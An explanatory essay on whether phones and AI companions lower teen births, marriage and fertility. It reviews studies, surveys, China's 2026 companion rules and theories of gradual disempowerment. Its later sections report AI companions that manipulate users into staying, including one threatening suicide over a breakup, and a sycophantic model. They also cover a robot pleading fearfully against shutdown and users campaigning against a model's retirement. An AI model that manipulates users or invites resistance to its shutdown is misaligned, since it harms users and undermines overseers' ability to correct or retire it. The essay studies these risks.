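Nathan Hudson and Hernan Moscoso Boedo, economists at the University of Cincinnati, make a broader argument about teenagers and digital technology in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (2026). In their model, each teenager spends free time either meeting friends or on the phone. If m is the share of the group on their phones, the two choices are worth:

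- meeting in person: α(1 − m) + θ
- using the phone: β + δm − p

Here θ is how much a particular teenager likes meeting in person, α is the value of having everyone else there, β is what the phone is worth on its own, δ is the extra value of having everyone else on their phones, and p is the phone's price. As more friends switch to phones, meeting in person becomes less worthwhile and having a phone becomes more worthwhile.

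A steady fall in price can therefore have a sudden effect. With the numbers Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use for illustration (α = 1, β = 1.5, δ = 2), the share of the group using phones rises gradually to about 11 percent as the price falls, then jumps to more than 99 percent. A small price rise wouldn't reverse the jump. One family taking away a child's phone wouldn't help much either, since the child's friends would still be on theirs.

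The researchers put the tipping point in 2006–2007, when more than half of American teenagers first had a mobile phone. Nearly all of those phones were basic mobiles, so texting fits the model at least as well as the iPhone does. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo treat the iPhone as a marker for the start of the wider digital era, which makes their theory harder to test than Myers and Hooper's.

The timing looks similar in many countries. In 19 rich countries, the typical teenage birth rate was falling by about 2.2 percent a year in the years just before smartphones arrived and by 6.9 percent a year a few years after. Australia followed the pattern even though it had no recession. The similarity across countries is good evidence against a purely American cause, such as a change in health insurance. But the iPhone reached nearly all of these countries in 2007 or 2008, so anything else that spread among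 rich countries at the time, such as Facebook, would fit the timing about as well.

Countries where mobile phones spread later are a better test. For 33 mostly poor countries, the researchers dated the start of the smartphone era to when mobile subscriptions became common. The decline in teenage births sped up there too, but only from 1.2 to 2.5 percent a year.

### Hills, cables and phone masts

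Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used terrain to help judge whether better internet access caused teenage births to fall. Hills make it expensive to lay cables and put up phone masts, so rugged American counties tend to have worse access for reasons unrelated to teenagers. They predicted each county's access from its ruggedness, then tested whether counties with better predicted access had larger falls in teenage births. They also followed counties over time to see whether births fell after access improved.

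| Fall in teenage births for 10 percentage points more access | Home broadband | 4G mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing counties, using ruggedness (2003–2018) | about 19% | about 10% |
| Following counties over four years | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Same, letting urban and rural trends differ | 0.6% | No clear effect |

The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 for broadband and about 140 for 4G. Broadband access rose by about 55 percentage points over the period. On the first estimate, that increase alone would have cut teenage births by roughly 65 percent, enough to account for almost all of the decline without contraception or any other cause. On the second, it would have cut them by less than 5 percent.

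Hudson and Moscoso Boedo say the methods measure different things, since a county's long-run internet access goes along with many other digital changes. That could explain some of the gap. But hilly terrain affects more than internet access. Rugged counties are poorer, and poverty is closely tied to teenage births. The researchers left income out of their main estimates because better internet access may itself raise incomes. When they included it, the broadband estimate shrank by 54 percent and the 4G estimate by 65 percent.

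The same method implies that a 10-point rise in 4G coverage adds between 2.7 and 4.0 teenage suicides per 100,000, against an average of 13.9. By that estimate, a 50-point rise would roughly double the average county's rate, or more than double it. Effects this large suggest that ruggedness also reflects other differences between counties.

The 4G result in the bottom row is also doubtful because it disappears when urban and rural counties can have different trends. Critics see the same weakness in the iPhone study. The researchers reply that 4G reached cities before the countryside, so this adjustment removes most of the variation they need. That fairly explains why the data can't settle the matter, but it leaves the 4G estimate with little support from this method. The broadband estimate is small, but it remains after the adjustment and is probably the most credible in the paper.

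Data from England and Wales provide some independent support. Pregnancies among under-18s fell by 1.3 percent a year before 2007 and 8.9 percent a year afterwards. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also report a similar link with mobile coverage across 294 local areas. The National Health Service provided free contraception throughout, so a change in its cost is unlikely to explain the faster decline.

### Why teenage births are a special case

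Teenage births were falling well before anyone had a smartphone. The economist Theodore Joyce noted this and called the phone hypothesis plausible but unproven, according to Ferra.ru's Russian news report *Смартфоны, особенно iPhone, «обвинили»… в снижении рождаемости* (2026). Hudson and Moscoso Boedo attribute the earlier decline to better contraception and teenagers waiting longer to have sex, but argue that phones sped it up. Among American girls aged 15 to 17, the pregnancy rate fell by 4.9 percent a year between 1991 and 2006 and by 9.8 percent a year between 2007 and 2020. The share of pregnancies ending in abortion hardly changed, so the girls were conceiving less often.

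Teenage girls could have conceived less often because they saw less of boys or because they used contraception more. Only the first would be a sign of weaker human ties, and survey results differ on whether it happened. In the survey Myers and Hooper use, the share of 15- to 19-year-olds who had recently had sex stayed at about a quarter between 2002 and 2017–2019, while contraceptive use the last time they had sex rose from 84 to 94 percent. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo rely on a survey of high-school students, in which the share who had ever had sex fell from 48 percent in 2007 to 38 percent in 2019. Myers and Hooper avoid that survey because they have doubts about its questions and because the number of schools taking part has collapsed.

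If the first survey is right, phones may have prevented teenage births mainly by making it easier to learn about contraception. That explanation would fit the iPhone study's results without involving loneliness.

The evidence on time with friends is just as indirect. Outside school and work, American 15- to 19-year-olds spent 141 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 43 in 2024, but Dowd observes that the figures were fairly flat during the years the iPhone study covers. Myers and Hooper tried to link time with friends directly to AT&T coverage and estimated a fall of about 20 percent for this age group. They had so few diaries that a difference that size could easily be chance, and they treat it as only suggestive.

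Some details don't fit the explanation that fewer couples are meeting. Births fell by similar amounts among married women (3.9 percent) and unmarried women (4.3 percent), and first births fell no more than later ones. A shortage of new couples should mostly affect unmarried women and first births, at least within four years. Myers and Hooper also found no effect among Black women, which they say is hard to reconcile with their broader account.

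A decline in teenage births is not obviously a loss, either, and most parents of a 16-year-old would welcome it. Cowen raises the question of whether it is a loss in *New paper on the iPhone and fertility* (2026), and Dowd notes that people used to regard teenage pregnancy itself as the crisis.

### Did phones keep people from marrying?

The evidence on marriage comes mainly from *Wide and Shallow*, in which Hudson and Moscoso Boedo argue that digital technology makes casual connections nearly effortless, so people put less time into the close relationships that lead to marriage and children. In their model, cheaper phones account for 43 percent of the fall in American fertility. But the model assumes that less time for close relationships means fewer couples and births, so the figure is how much phones could explain if that assumption is true. Their supporting evidence includes a drop in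 the number of confidants Americans had between 1985 and 2004, but much of that drop was probably a survey error.

They also compared women who came of age before and after 4G arrived in their county, again using ruggedness. They estimated that full 4G coverage between the ages of 18 and 25 lowered the share of women who had ever married by 34 percentage points. Only about half of American women aged 25 to 34 have ever married, so this estimate is very hard to believe.

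Their later paper, *Disengaged* (2026), is more cautious and supplies some of the best evidence against smartphones as the main cause of the decline in marriage. Among American men aged 21 to 30 without a college degree, the married share fell from 32 percent in 2005–2007 to 21 percent in 2015–2019. But the decline slowed from about 1.7 points a year before 2007 to about 0.6 afterwards. If smartphones had been the main cause, it should have sped up.

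*Disengaged* compares people born in different years in the same area and finds that those who were young when 4G arrived married less than those who were slightly older. The change followed the spread of 4G more closely than it followed the recession. It appeared among women generally and among men without degrees, but not among men with degrees. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo present this as supporting evidence and don't claim that it measures the size of the effect.

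Time diaries suggest how smartphones might reduce marriage and births. Between 2003–2007 and 2015–2019, single men without degrees came to spend 34 more minutes a day on solitary screen leisure and 20 fewer minutes a day with friends. Their working hours barely changed.

Phones also bring couples together. By 2017, 39 percent of new heterosexual couples in the United States had met online, compared with 4 percent in the mid-1990s. But making it easier to meet may not lead more people to form lasting relationships. A study cited in *Wide and Shallow* found that when the dating app Tinder spread through American colleges, students had more casual sex but did not form more long-term relationships.

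### From phones to AI company

If Myers and Hooper are right, a technology can affect a whole generation while few people own it, so low use of AI companions would not rule out a broad effect. About 4 percent of American adults now use chatbots for companionship, not far from the 5.5 percent who had an iPhone in 2010. But a broad effect from so few owners is the part of the iPhone study that its critics find hardest to accept, so it is a weak basis for expecting the same of AI.

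AI companionship also lacks one of the forces that cause a sudden shift away from meeting in Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model of phones, because Replika doesn't become more useful to someone when their friends use it too. In the model, this sudden shift, or tipping, requires people's influence on one another to be strong relative to the differences in their taste for company. With the paper's illustrative numbers, this relative strength is 2.5 for phones, and tipping requires more than 1. Setting δ to zero, to represent a product whose usefulness doesn't depend on friends, lowers it to about 0.83, so people would drift away from meeting gradually.

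Gradual change can still be large. A value of 0.83 gives a social multiplier of up to six, reached when the most people are undecided between staying in and going out. The numbers are invented, so the example can show how the two technologies differ but not how large either effect is.

The phone studies can't show what happens when a technology replaces human company, because in 2010 the sense of company people got through a phone usually came from another person. Smartphones also brought pornography, contraceptive advice, games, dating apps and messages from friends all at once, and nobody has separated their effects on births. *Wide and Shallow* suggests that digital products can replace some of what a partner provides, such as approval, stimulation and a sense of company, but not practical help, physical closeness, shared risks or children.

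## Could AI partners reduce marriage and births further?

AI partners could plausibly reduce marriage and births, but there is no direct evidence yet that they do. In two recent American surveys, 10 and 15 percent of young adults said they regularly used a chatbot as a romantic partner. If 10 percent of young adults did so and this made them a fifth less likely to form a couple, the number of new couples would fall by about 2 percent, or 4 percent if the people they would have paired up with stayed single too. China introduced rules on AI companions in July 2026. Many commentators think the aim is to raise the birth rate, but the rules don't mention births.

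### Who has an AI partner?

Two of the most widely quoted surveys come from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, a Mormon university. The first, *Counterfeit Connections*, came out in 2025 and covered 3,000 Americans. According to Content Engine's *Virtual Valentines?*, 19 percent said they had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. Among those aged 18 to 30, 31 percent of men and 23 percent of women said so. These figures would include people who tried it once as a joke.

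The second survey, reported in *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), covered people aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. It found that 15 percent regularly used a chatbot that simulated a committed partner, and another 20 to 30 percent had at least experimented with one. Regular use was more common among men, but more than 10 percent of the women and more than 17 percent of married people also reported it, according to LeoDex's *Half of Young Adults Hide AI Romantic Companion Use From Partners*.

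| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley Institute, 2025 | Adults of all ages | Have chatted with a simulated romantic partner | 19% |
| Willoughby and colleagues | Ages 18–30, with a human partner | Regularly use a simulated romantic partner | 15% |
| Gallup | Ages 18–28 | Used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month | 10% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Adults of all ages | Use chatbots for companionship | 4% |

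These results can be reconciled. People aged 18 to 28 make up less than a fifth of American adults, so Gallup's 10 percent amounts to under 2 percent of all adults, which fits within Pew's 4 percent. The 19 percent is higher mainly because it includes anyone who has ever tried an AI partner.

One sponsor, the Wheatley Institute, aims to fortify "family, religion, and constitutional government". Another, the Institute for Family Studies, co-published the second report and aims to strengthen marriage. Willoughby and colleagues call AI romance "counterfeit" and advise against using the word "relationship" for it. That doesn't make their figures wrong, but they sometimes overstate what the figures show. For example, they say the 2025 survey found that a quarter of people in their twenties had "some regular engagement" with an AI partner, but the survey counted anyone who had chatted with one.

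Similarly, one of the survey report's headings states that AI partners "decrease the stability" of real relationships. Users did report less stable relationships and worse communication with their partners, but the survey questioned people only once. The text below the heading includes the caveat that people in unhappy relationships may be the ones who turn to AI. Half of the regular users wished their human partner behaved more like their AI partner, and 30 percent said their human partner knew nothing about the AI one.

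Only 7 percent of singles were open to having an AI partner in an Institute for Family Studies survey of 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 39, although a quarter of all respondents thought AI could replace real-life romance (Ethical Psychology (2025)). Using an AI companion may make someone less appealing to potential partners. Two in five singles told the dating company Match Group that they would refuse to date someone who used an AI companion app, rising to 51 percent among women aged 18 to 24, according to Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026).

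In China, the typical AI companion customer may be a woman. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab says the leading Chinese companion apps mostly advertise male characters to educated urban women aged 25 to 35 (The Irish Times' *Is this the way the world ends?*). Many of these women moved to cities for work while men their age stayed behind.

### Sixteen young adults and their AI partners

For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker of the University of Washington interviewed 16 people who had formed a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories.

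Most thought the relationship had been good for them. They felt understood, and several said they had become less anxious or better at handling their emotions. One woman called her AI girlfriend "a trial run". Its pep talks gave her the confidence to approach people when she started college, and she made many good friends. One man's former girlfriend had objected to his talking to anyone else. He thought the AI's encouragement had prepared him to be a better boyfriend. Another woman became calmer and more patient but found it harder to comfort other people, because she had grown used to getting all the comfort herself.

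The relationships also raised people's expectations of human partners. Some of these expectations were sensible, such as wanting a partner who listens or isn't possessive. Others would be hard to meet. One man wished a future girlfriend would be "a little more obedient", like the one he had created. Another compared the people he met with xAI's chatbot Grok, which he considered a perfect model.

The paper's abstract says the relationships left participants less interested in human romance, but the results section reports this for only some of them and quotes two. One was the woman who had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend. The other said her AI partner was so close to her ideal that she could now accept a marriage arranged by her family, even one without love. Her interest in human romance had fallen, but she might still marry and have children.

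Chen and Hiniker found their participants through online forums and by contacting people who had posted about their AI partners, so people who quickly lost interest are probably missing. The study also had no comparison group, so it can show how AI romance might change someone's plans but not how often it does.

### Would users otherwise have found someone?

AI partners could reduce the number of couples because they offer affection, attention and sexual talk with no risk of rejection. Some users will fall in love with one and won't look for anyone else while they feel that way. Those who later try dating may find people disappointing by comparison, and they will have had less practice. If AI partners keep even a modest share of young people out of dating for years, there will be fewer couples and probably fewer children.

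Defenders of AI romance reply that many users would have been single anyway. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants turned to AI because he thought he was ugly and few people had seemed interested in him. If he would have stayed single without the AI, it didn't keep him from a relationship, and it may not have deprived anyone else of one. Defenders also argue that people can have both AI and human romance, because AI romance is a different kind of thing, closer to pornography or a novel. Having an AI to talk to may also make it easier for someone who dreads being alone to leave or avoid a bad relationship.

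The surveys of people with partners weaken the first reply and support the second. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* suggests that young people in relationships are at least as likely as others to use AI companions, so users can't all be people with no prospects. But millions of people evidently have both a human partner and an AI one, so using an AI partner doesn't by itself take someone out of human relationships.

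To learn whether AI partners make people less likely to find a human partner, researchers would need to follow similar single people, some with AI partners and some without, and compare how many in each group did. Comparing how often users and non-users date wouldn't settle the question, because lonely people are more likely to turn to chatbots, as Folk and Dunn found, and may have been unlikely to meet someone anyway.

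### Jobs as well as chatbots

AI could also affect marriage through work. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* quotes the sociologist Alice Evans, who describes a possible "double squeeze" in which AI cuts graduates' wages while AI companions provide affection on demand. Young people would then have less to offer a partner and less reason to look for one. Brad Wilcox, a senior fellow at the institute, expects this combination would push marriage and fertility to new lows.

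Daniel Hess, who wrote the article, campaigns for higher birth rates and is a father of six. He thinks AI will probably lower births but says the question is still open. He concedes that robots might one day help with childcare, or that AI might become good at matchmaking. Most singles in the Match Group survey said AI already helped them with dating profiles and conversations, though such help doesn't necessarily lead to a lasting relationship.

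The effect of lost jobs would depend on who loses them. Hess cites research in which higher incomes for men go with more children and higher incomes for women tend to go with fewer. Births could fall if AI mainly replaces men's work, but the same research suggests they might fall less, or even rise, if it mainly replaces women's. Neither change would be an effect of AI partners, although people could easily blame them if marriage declines in the 2030s among graduates who have lost their jobs.

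### How large could the effect be?

Suppose 10 percent of young adults use an AI partner, and this makes them 20 percent less likely to form a couple in a given year. If everyone else forms couples at the same rate as before, the number of new couples falls by 2 percent (10 percent of 20 percent).

But a couple takes two people, so each user who stays at home may also leave somebody else single. If none of the people left single finds another partner, the number of couples falls by almost 4 percent, because the chance that any two people get together is multiplied by 0.98 for each of them, and 0.98 × 0.98 is about 0.96.

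| Share with an AI partner | How much less often they form couples | Fall in couples, others unaffected | Fall in couples, if would-be partners stay single |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 28% |

The fall could also be smaller than the third column suggests. In a town with more single men than single women, a man who drops out may make room for another man, leaving the number of couples almost unchanged. If the women who had become choosier dropped out instead, each would be harder to replace.

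If births fell in proportion to new couples, 2 percent fewer new couples would lower the American fertility rate from 1.62 children per woman to about 1.59. That is roughly the average yearly decline between 2007 and 2023. It is also smaller than Myers and Hooper's estimate of the iPhone's effect, which works out to about 3 to 5 percent fewer births by 2011. An effect this size wouldn't transform a country, and it would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in birth rates.

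The 20 percent and 50 percent figures are both assumptions. The table mostly shows what a large effect would require. For AI partners to cut the number of couples by a quarter, about 30 percent of young adults would need to have one and become half as likely to pair up, and their would-be partners would also have to stay single. The calculation leaves out existing couples who separate because of an AI partner and people who find a partner because an AI gave them confidence.

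### Delay or replacement?

The effect of AI partners on births would depend heavily on whether people use them for a few months or for life. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants used theirs to get through a difficult period. One woman started after a breakup and deleted the app about two months later, when she was spending more time with friends. One man lost interest when his exams ended.

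Others found it harder to leave. Seven of the 16 people had broken up with an AI partner, and five of those went back, often because they were lonely. The products may make leaving harder. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports that some AI companions coax users to keep talking, and that one responded to talk of a breakup by threatening suicide. None of the relationships had lasted longer than two years, so they can't show whether AI partners prevent marriages or postpone them.

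Birth statistics would also be slow to show the difference. Suppose that over ten years, the share of people who have their children two years later because of an AI partner rises steadily from zero to 10 percent, and that they all have as many children as they otherwise would. The average age at birth rises by 0.2 years, so a fifth of a year's births move out of the decade. This lowers the decade's births by 2 percent, the same as in the first example, although nobody ends up with fewer children. Once the delay stopped growing, annual births would return to their earlier level.

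Some of the delayed births would never happen. A woman who starts looking for a partner at 36 instead of 31 has less time to find one and conceive, so she may have one child when she wanted two.

### Would fewer births be a loss?

Whether having fewer children is a loss to people depends partly on what they wanted. Someone who hoped for a family, spent ten years with an AI partner and then found it was too late has lost something important, even if those years were pleasant. Someone who never wanted children and is content with an AI has not, though the two cases look the same in the birth rate.

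Marriage and birth statistics can also miss losses. If the woman who could accept a loveless marriage enters one and has two children, the statistics will show no decline, even though her husband may have wanted a wife who loved him.

Even if every AI user were happy, a fall in marriage and births would harm other people. People who want a partner have fewer to choose from when others stop looking. Fewer children also means fewer workers later to pay for pensions and care for the old, and a village school may close for lack of pupils. However, the argument about workers is hard to reconcile with the prediction that AI will destroy young people's jobs. A country where AI does much of the work might need fewer workers, although it would still have to find a way to tax what the AI produced.

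Even if fewer births are a loss, that alone doesn't justify government restrictions on AI partners. Restrictions would take a comfort away from lonely people so that some of them might have children. The case for restrictions is stronger when a product misleads its users or makes it hard for them to leave, because restricting it would also protect them.

### China's rules on AI companions

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them in April with four other government bodies, including the economic planning agency and the police ministry. The rules cover AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and teaching tools that don't offer such interaction. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*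 (2026), gives the full text.

The main requirements are:

- Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companion services.
- Services may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and companies may not make it a goal to replace social interaction.
- Users must receive a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and a pop-up telling them they are talking to an AI if they show signs of dependence.
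- Companies must step in when a user's life is in danger, and alert a guardian or emergency contact.
- Users must be able to leave easily, and the service may not keep the conversation going to stop them.
- Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the authorities.

Fines can reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if someone's life or health is harmed. These are small sums for a large technology company. The authorities can also order a service to close.

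The rules still allow adults to have AI partners, and they never mention marriage, births or population. Their stated purposes are the healthy development of these services, national security, the public interest and people's legal rights. When the regulator announced the rules, an official also pointed to concerns about mental well-being, according to China's state-run international channel, CGTN (2026). On the day they took effect, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gave emotional dependency as the reason. It cited a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 percent said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. It also reported experts' fears of a broader decline in social connection, which is close to the worry about displacement, but did not mention births.

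Foreign coverage was more direct about the motive. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Dupré, 2026) relays reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Economist that the falling birth rate was a core motive. It quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who studies Chinese AI from outside the government. He listed mental health and addiction as concerns alongside the marriage market. Qian had made a similar inference from the draft rules. Slashdot's summary of a Guardian article, *Chinese Government Fears AI Might Replace Human Intimacy* (2026), attributes the worry about marriage to officials themselves.

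Many Chinese people suspect the same. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old in Chengdu, told Fortune (*'I still miss him'*, 2026) that the government bans any app "getting women too engaged to give birth in real life". The suspicion is reasonable, because China's population fell in 2025 for the fourth year running and the government is encouraging people to have more children. But experts quoted in the same article pointed to suicides among young Americans and to China's habit of regulating early. A government concerned mainly with births would also have had little reason to ban AI partners for 15-year-olds but leave them legal for 30-year-old women. Births may well have been one motive, but the published reasons are dependence, mental health and the protection of minors.

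The rules affected adults too, because several companies closed their companion features to everyone. Tencent removed its features two weeks early, and ByteDance and Alibaba removed theirs on the day the rules took effect, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Li Linlin, 24, lost an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. She told Fortune she had cried for days.

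Closures like these might have shown whether people who lose an AI partner start dating, but many users may have found another AI partner instead. ByteDance gave users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, a sister app, and other chatbot companies reported an influx of new users.

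## Could weaker human ties cost people control over their society?

Nobody has shown that AI relationships have reduced people's control over their society, and most of the argument that they could is theory. Two parts of it have some evidence: companies can already change or end large numbers of AI relationships at will, and users who protested the loss of one ChatGPT model in 2025 got it back for about six months. The claim that weaker friendships would weaken democracy is mostly conjecture, and in the Javanese villages Olken studied, participation fell without any sign that local government got worse. Weaker ties would probably matter most if AI were already taking over the work of people and the state, because people would then need one another to defend their remaining influence.

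### Culture without human hosts

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues point out that economies, states and cultures have always needed people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and beliefs need someone to pass them on. People influence these systems partly on purpose, by voting or boycotting, but also because the systems can't run without them. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to run schools, whoever wins the election. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. People could then lose influence permanently without any AI system seizing power.

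The researchers use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices, values, art and media, which they treat as competing to spread, much as species do. Many customs spread because they help the people who follow them. Harmful ones can spread too, but one that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. Kulveit's post *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* gives an example from southern Africa. In 1856, a young woman named Nongqawuse prophesied that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, some 40,000 people starved, and the belief died out. Beliefs needed people to hold them, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be, though in this case the limit took effect very late.

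AI could remove that limit. The printing press carried ideas between people, but an AI system can write, select and pass on ideas itself. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested putting glue in pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote an article, which AI systems then cited when recommending an eighth of a cup. Ideas that spread this way don't have to be good for people. Kulveit compares them to a virus that has jumped species and can kill its new hosts without endangering its own survival.

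One reader fairly objected in a comment on the post that most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa people to spread either, yet there are now more than nine million Xhosa. Very harmful culture becomes possible when culture no longer needs people to spread it, but that doesn't make it likely. An AI companion character still spreads only as long as users enjoy it or pay for it. But those users don't need to have friends or children, so a character that left them contented and isolated could be a commercial success.

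*Gradual Disempowerment* gives three reasons to expect AI to take over more of culture. First, AI can supply unlimited affection, patience and understanding, which few people can get from others, so people have a reason to turn to it even where its company is worse. Second, societies are slow to build defences against new risks, as they were with spam and online radicalisation. Third, as more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it miss out on more.

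The first reason applies well to AI companions, but the other two are less convincing. Some defences are already forming, since China regulated companions less than four years after ChatGPT's release and many singles say they would refuse to date someone who uses one. The pressure not to miss out applies more to AI assistants than to companions.

The researchers distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, AI companions would serve as colleagues, advisers, therapists and lovers, and people may live well but have less say in where their culture goes. The researchers compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but which have little influence on the countries around them. They concede that such a world is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but people would find it harder to correct a culture that had begun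 to harm them. In absolute disempowerment, people no longer understand or benefit from the culture around them, and AI-driven movements may use them as a resource. Today's AI companions have some bearing on the first outcome and very little on the second.

### Would people notice?

Kulveit writes in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* that disempowerment "will probably feel fine" because culture will supply reasons to welcome it. People may come to see handing the future to AI as moral progress. When a reader asked for examples, he suggested that people might give their wealth to AI systems they regard as humanity's rightful successors, or retreat into simulated pleasure. AI-mediated culture might also gradually restrict people's freedom in the name of preventing harm.

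A reader in Belgium replied that if the police still protect property and elections still take place, these are cases of people using their freedom badly. That would be a pity, but people already waste their resources in many ways. The two disagree about whether a choice is still someone's own when AI has shaped the values behind it. People have always got their values from parents, priests and advertisers, so influence alone can't be the problem. It matters more whether they can change their minds and still hear objections, which often come from friends.

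The claim is also hard to test. If people can be disempowered without knowing it and still be content, surveys that find them content aren't evidence against the claim.

### Less influence from other people

Friends also pass on the influence of other people they know. Knox and colleagues consider what might happen as AI companions fill more places in these networks. A man who makes cruel jokes about immigrants may stop when his brother-in-law, who married one, objects. If he tells the jokes to a chatbot that affirms whatever he thinks, nobody objects. With less of this pressure, a society's values could stop changing, which the researchers call value lock-in. People would also hear less about one another's troubles and so have less reason to help.

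The researchers add that similar companions could make their users more alike, while agreeable ones could reinforce each user's eccentric beliefs. They doubt that these effects would cancel out. Both could happen at once. For example, people might take the same holidays but believe different things about vaccines. The researchers present all this as hypotheses for others to test.

So far the shift must be small. If people average less than a minute a day using AI for company and 35 minutes socialising, AI accounts for under 3 percent of the combined time. Some people do confide mainly in a chatbot, and a minute's advice about a marriage may have more influence than an hour's talk about football. But a society's values are unlikely to stop changing while nearly all its personal conversations are still between people.

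The worry about value lock-in also conflicts with the worry about central control. A company can quickly change what its companions encourage, so norms might become easier to change than before. People would still have lost influence, because the company would be changing the norms.

### The company inside the relationship

An AI relationship has a third party, the company that runs the AI. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) illustrates this with a story about Brad, a lonely novelist who lives for decades with Amer, an AI companion made by the fictional Dotori Co. The company can rewrite Amer's personality, runs the systems that store Brad's most private thoughts, and can end the relationship. Brad can't leave without upending his daily life, so his attachment also protects the company from competitors. Amer also has no family who might notice if Brad were being exploited,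 as in-laws may in a marriage.

The story is a legal thought experiment, but companies already have some of these powers. In 2023 Replika withdrew erotic role-play, and users described the change as the death of their companion (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*). In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Such changes may protect some users, but the company alone decides whether to make them.

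There is no good evidence that a company has used AI companions to change people's politics. The closest precedents involve general chatbots. Knox and colleagues mention that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 misrepresents the status of Taiwan, and that xAI instructed its chatbot Grok to limit what it said about Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Knox and colleagues expect companions to be more persuasive than ordinary chatbots because they have intimate information about their users, which is plausible but untested.

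Even weak persuasion could matter if it all went in one direction. Suppose a tenth of voters confide in the same company's AI, and it persuades one in fifty of them to switch from one large party to the other. Then 0.2 percent of all voters switch, and the gap between the parties changes by 0.4 percentage points. That would decide only a very close election, and rival companies might push the other way. People can also avoid a company's daily control by running an openly released model on their own computer, but the choices its developers made in training would still affect them.

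### Users who resist a shutdown

AI safety researchers have long asked whether an AI system would let people switch it off. Knox and colleagues ask whether people who care about the system would let anyone switch it off, even if they believed it was dangerous. They call this the "empathic shutdown problem". In one experiment they cite, participants left a small robot on more often when it objected fearfully to being turned off than when it didn't object, and many gave compassion as their reason. In 2022 Google dismissed an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had looked for a lawyer to represent its chatbot LaMDA and had made confidential information public.

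The closest thing to a large-scale test came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, from most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and a Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning". Within days, OpenAI brought the model back as an option. Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also resented losing the choice of model.

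OpenAI cancelled an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the new version flattered people too much. According to Cheong, the company later faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's validating replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment itself a safety problem.

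However, the protest only delayed the removal, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The campaign was vocal, and Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, which suggests a small group can have a large effect, though OpenAI also had a commercial reason to retain paying customers. In China, companies closed their companion features to adults in July 2026 despite users' grief. Attached users seem able to slow a shutdown when the company has something to lose, but not to stop one that a company or government is determined to carry out.

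### What real conversations show

The best data on AI and personal autonomy come from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI models to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. They also looked for signs that any of these effects had occurred, such as expressions of regret.

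| What could go wrong | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions against the user's values | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes conversations with only moderate potential, so one of its rates is higher than the severe rate beside it. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type, according to Anthropic's summary. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. For example, Claude would call a user's partner "toxic" and tell the user to leave, or write a message that the user sent word for word and then regretted. Users nearly always asked for this help.

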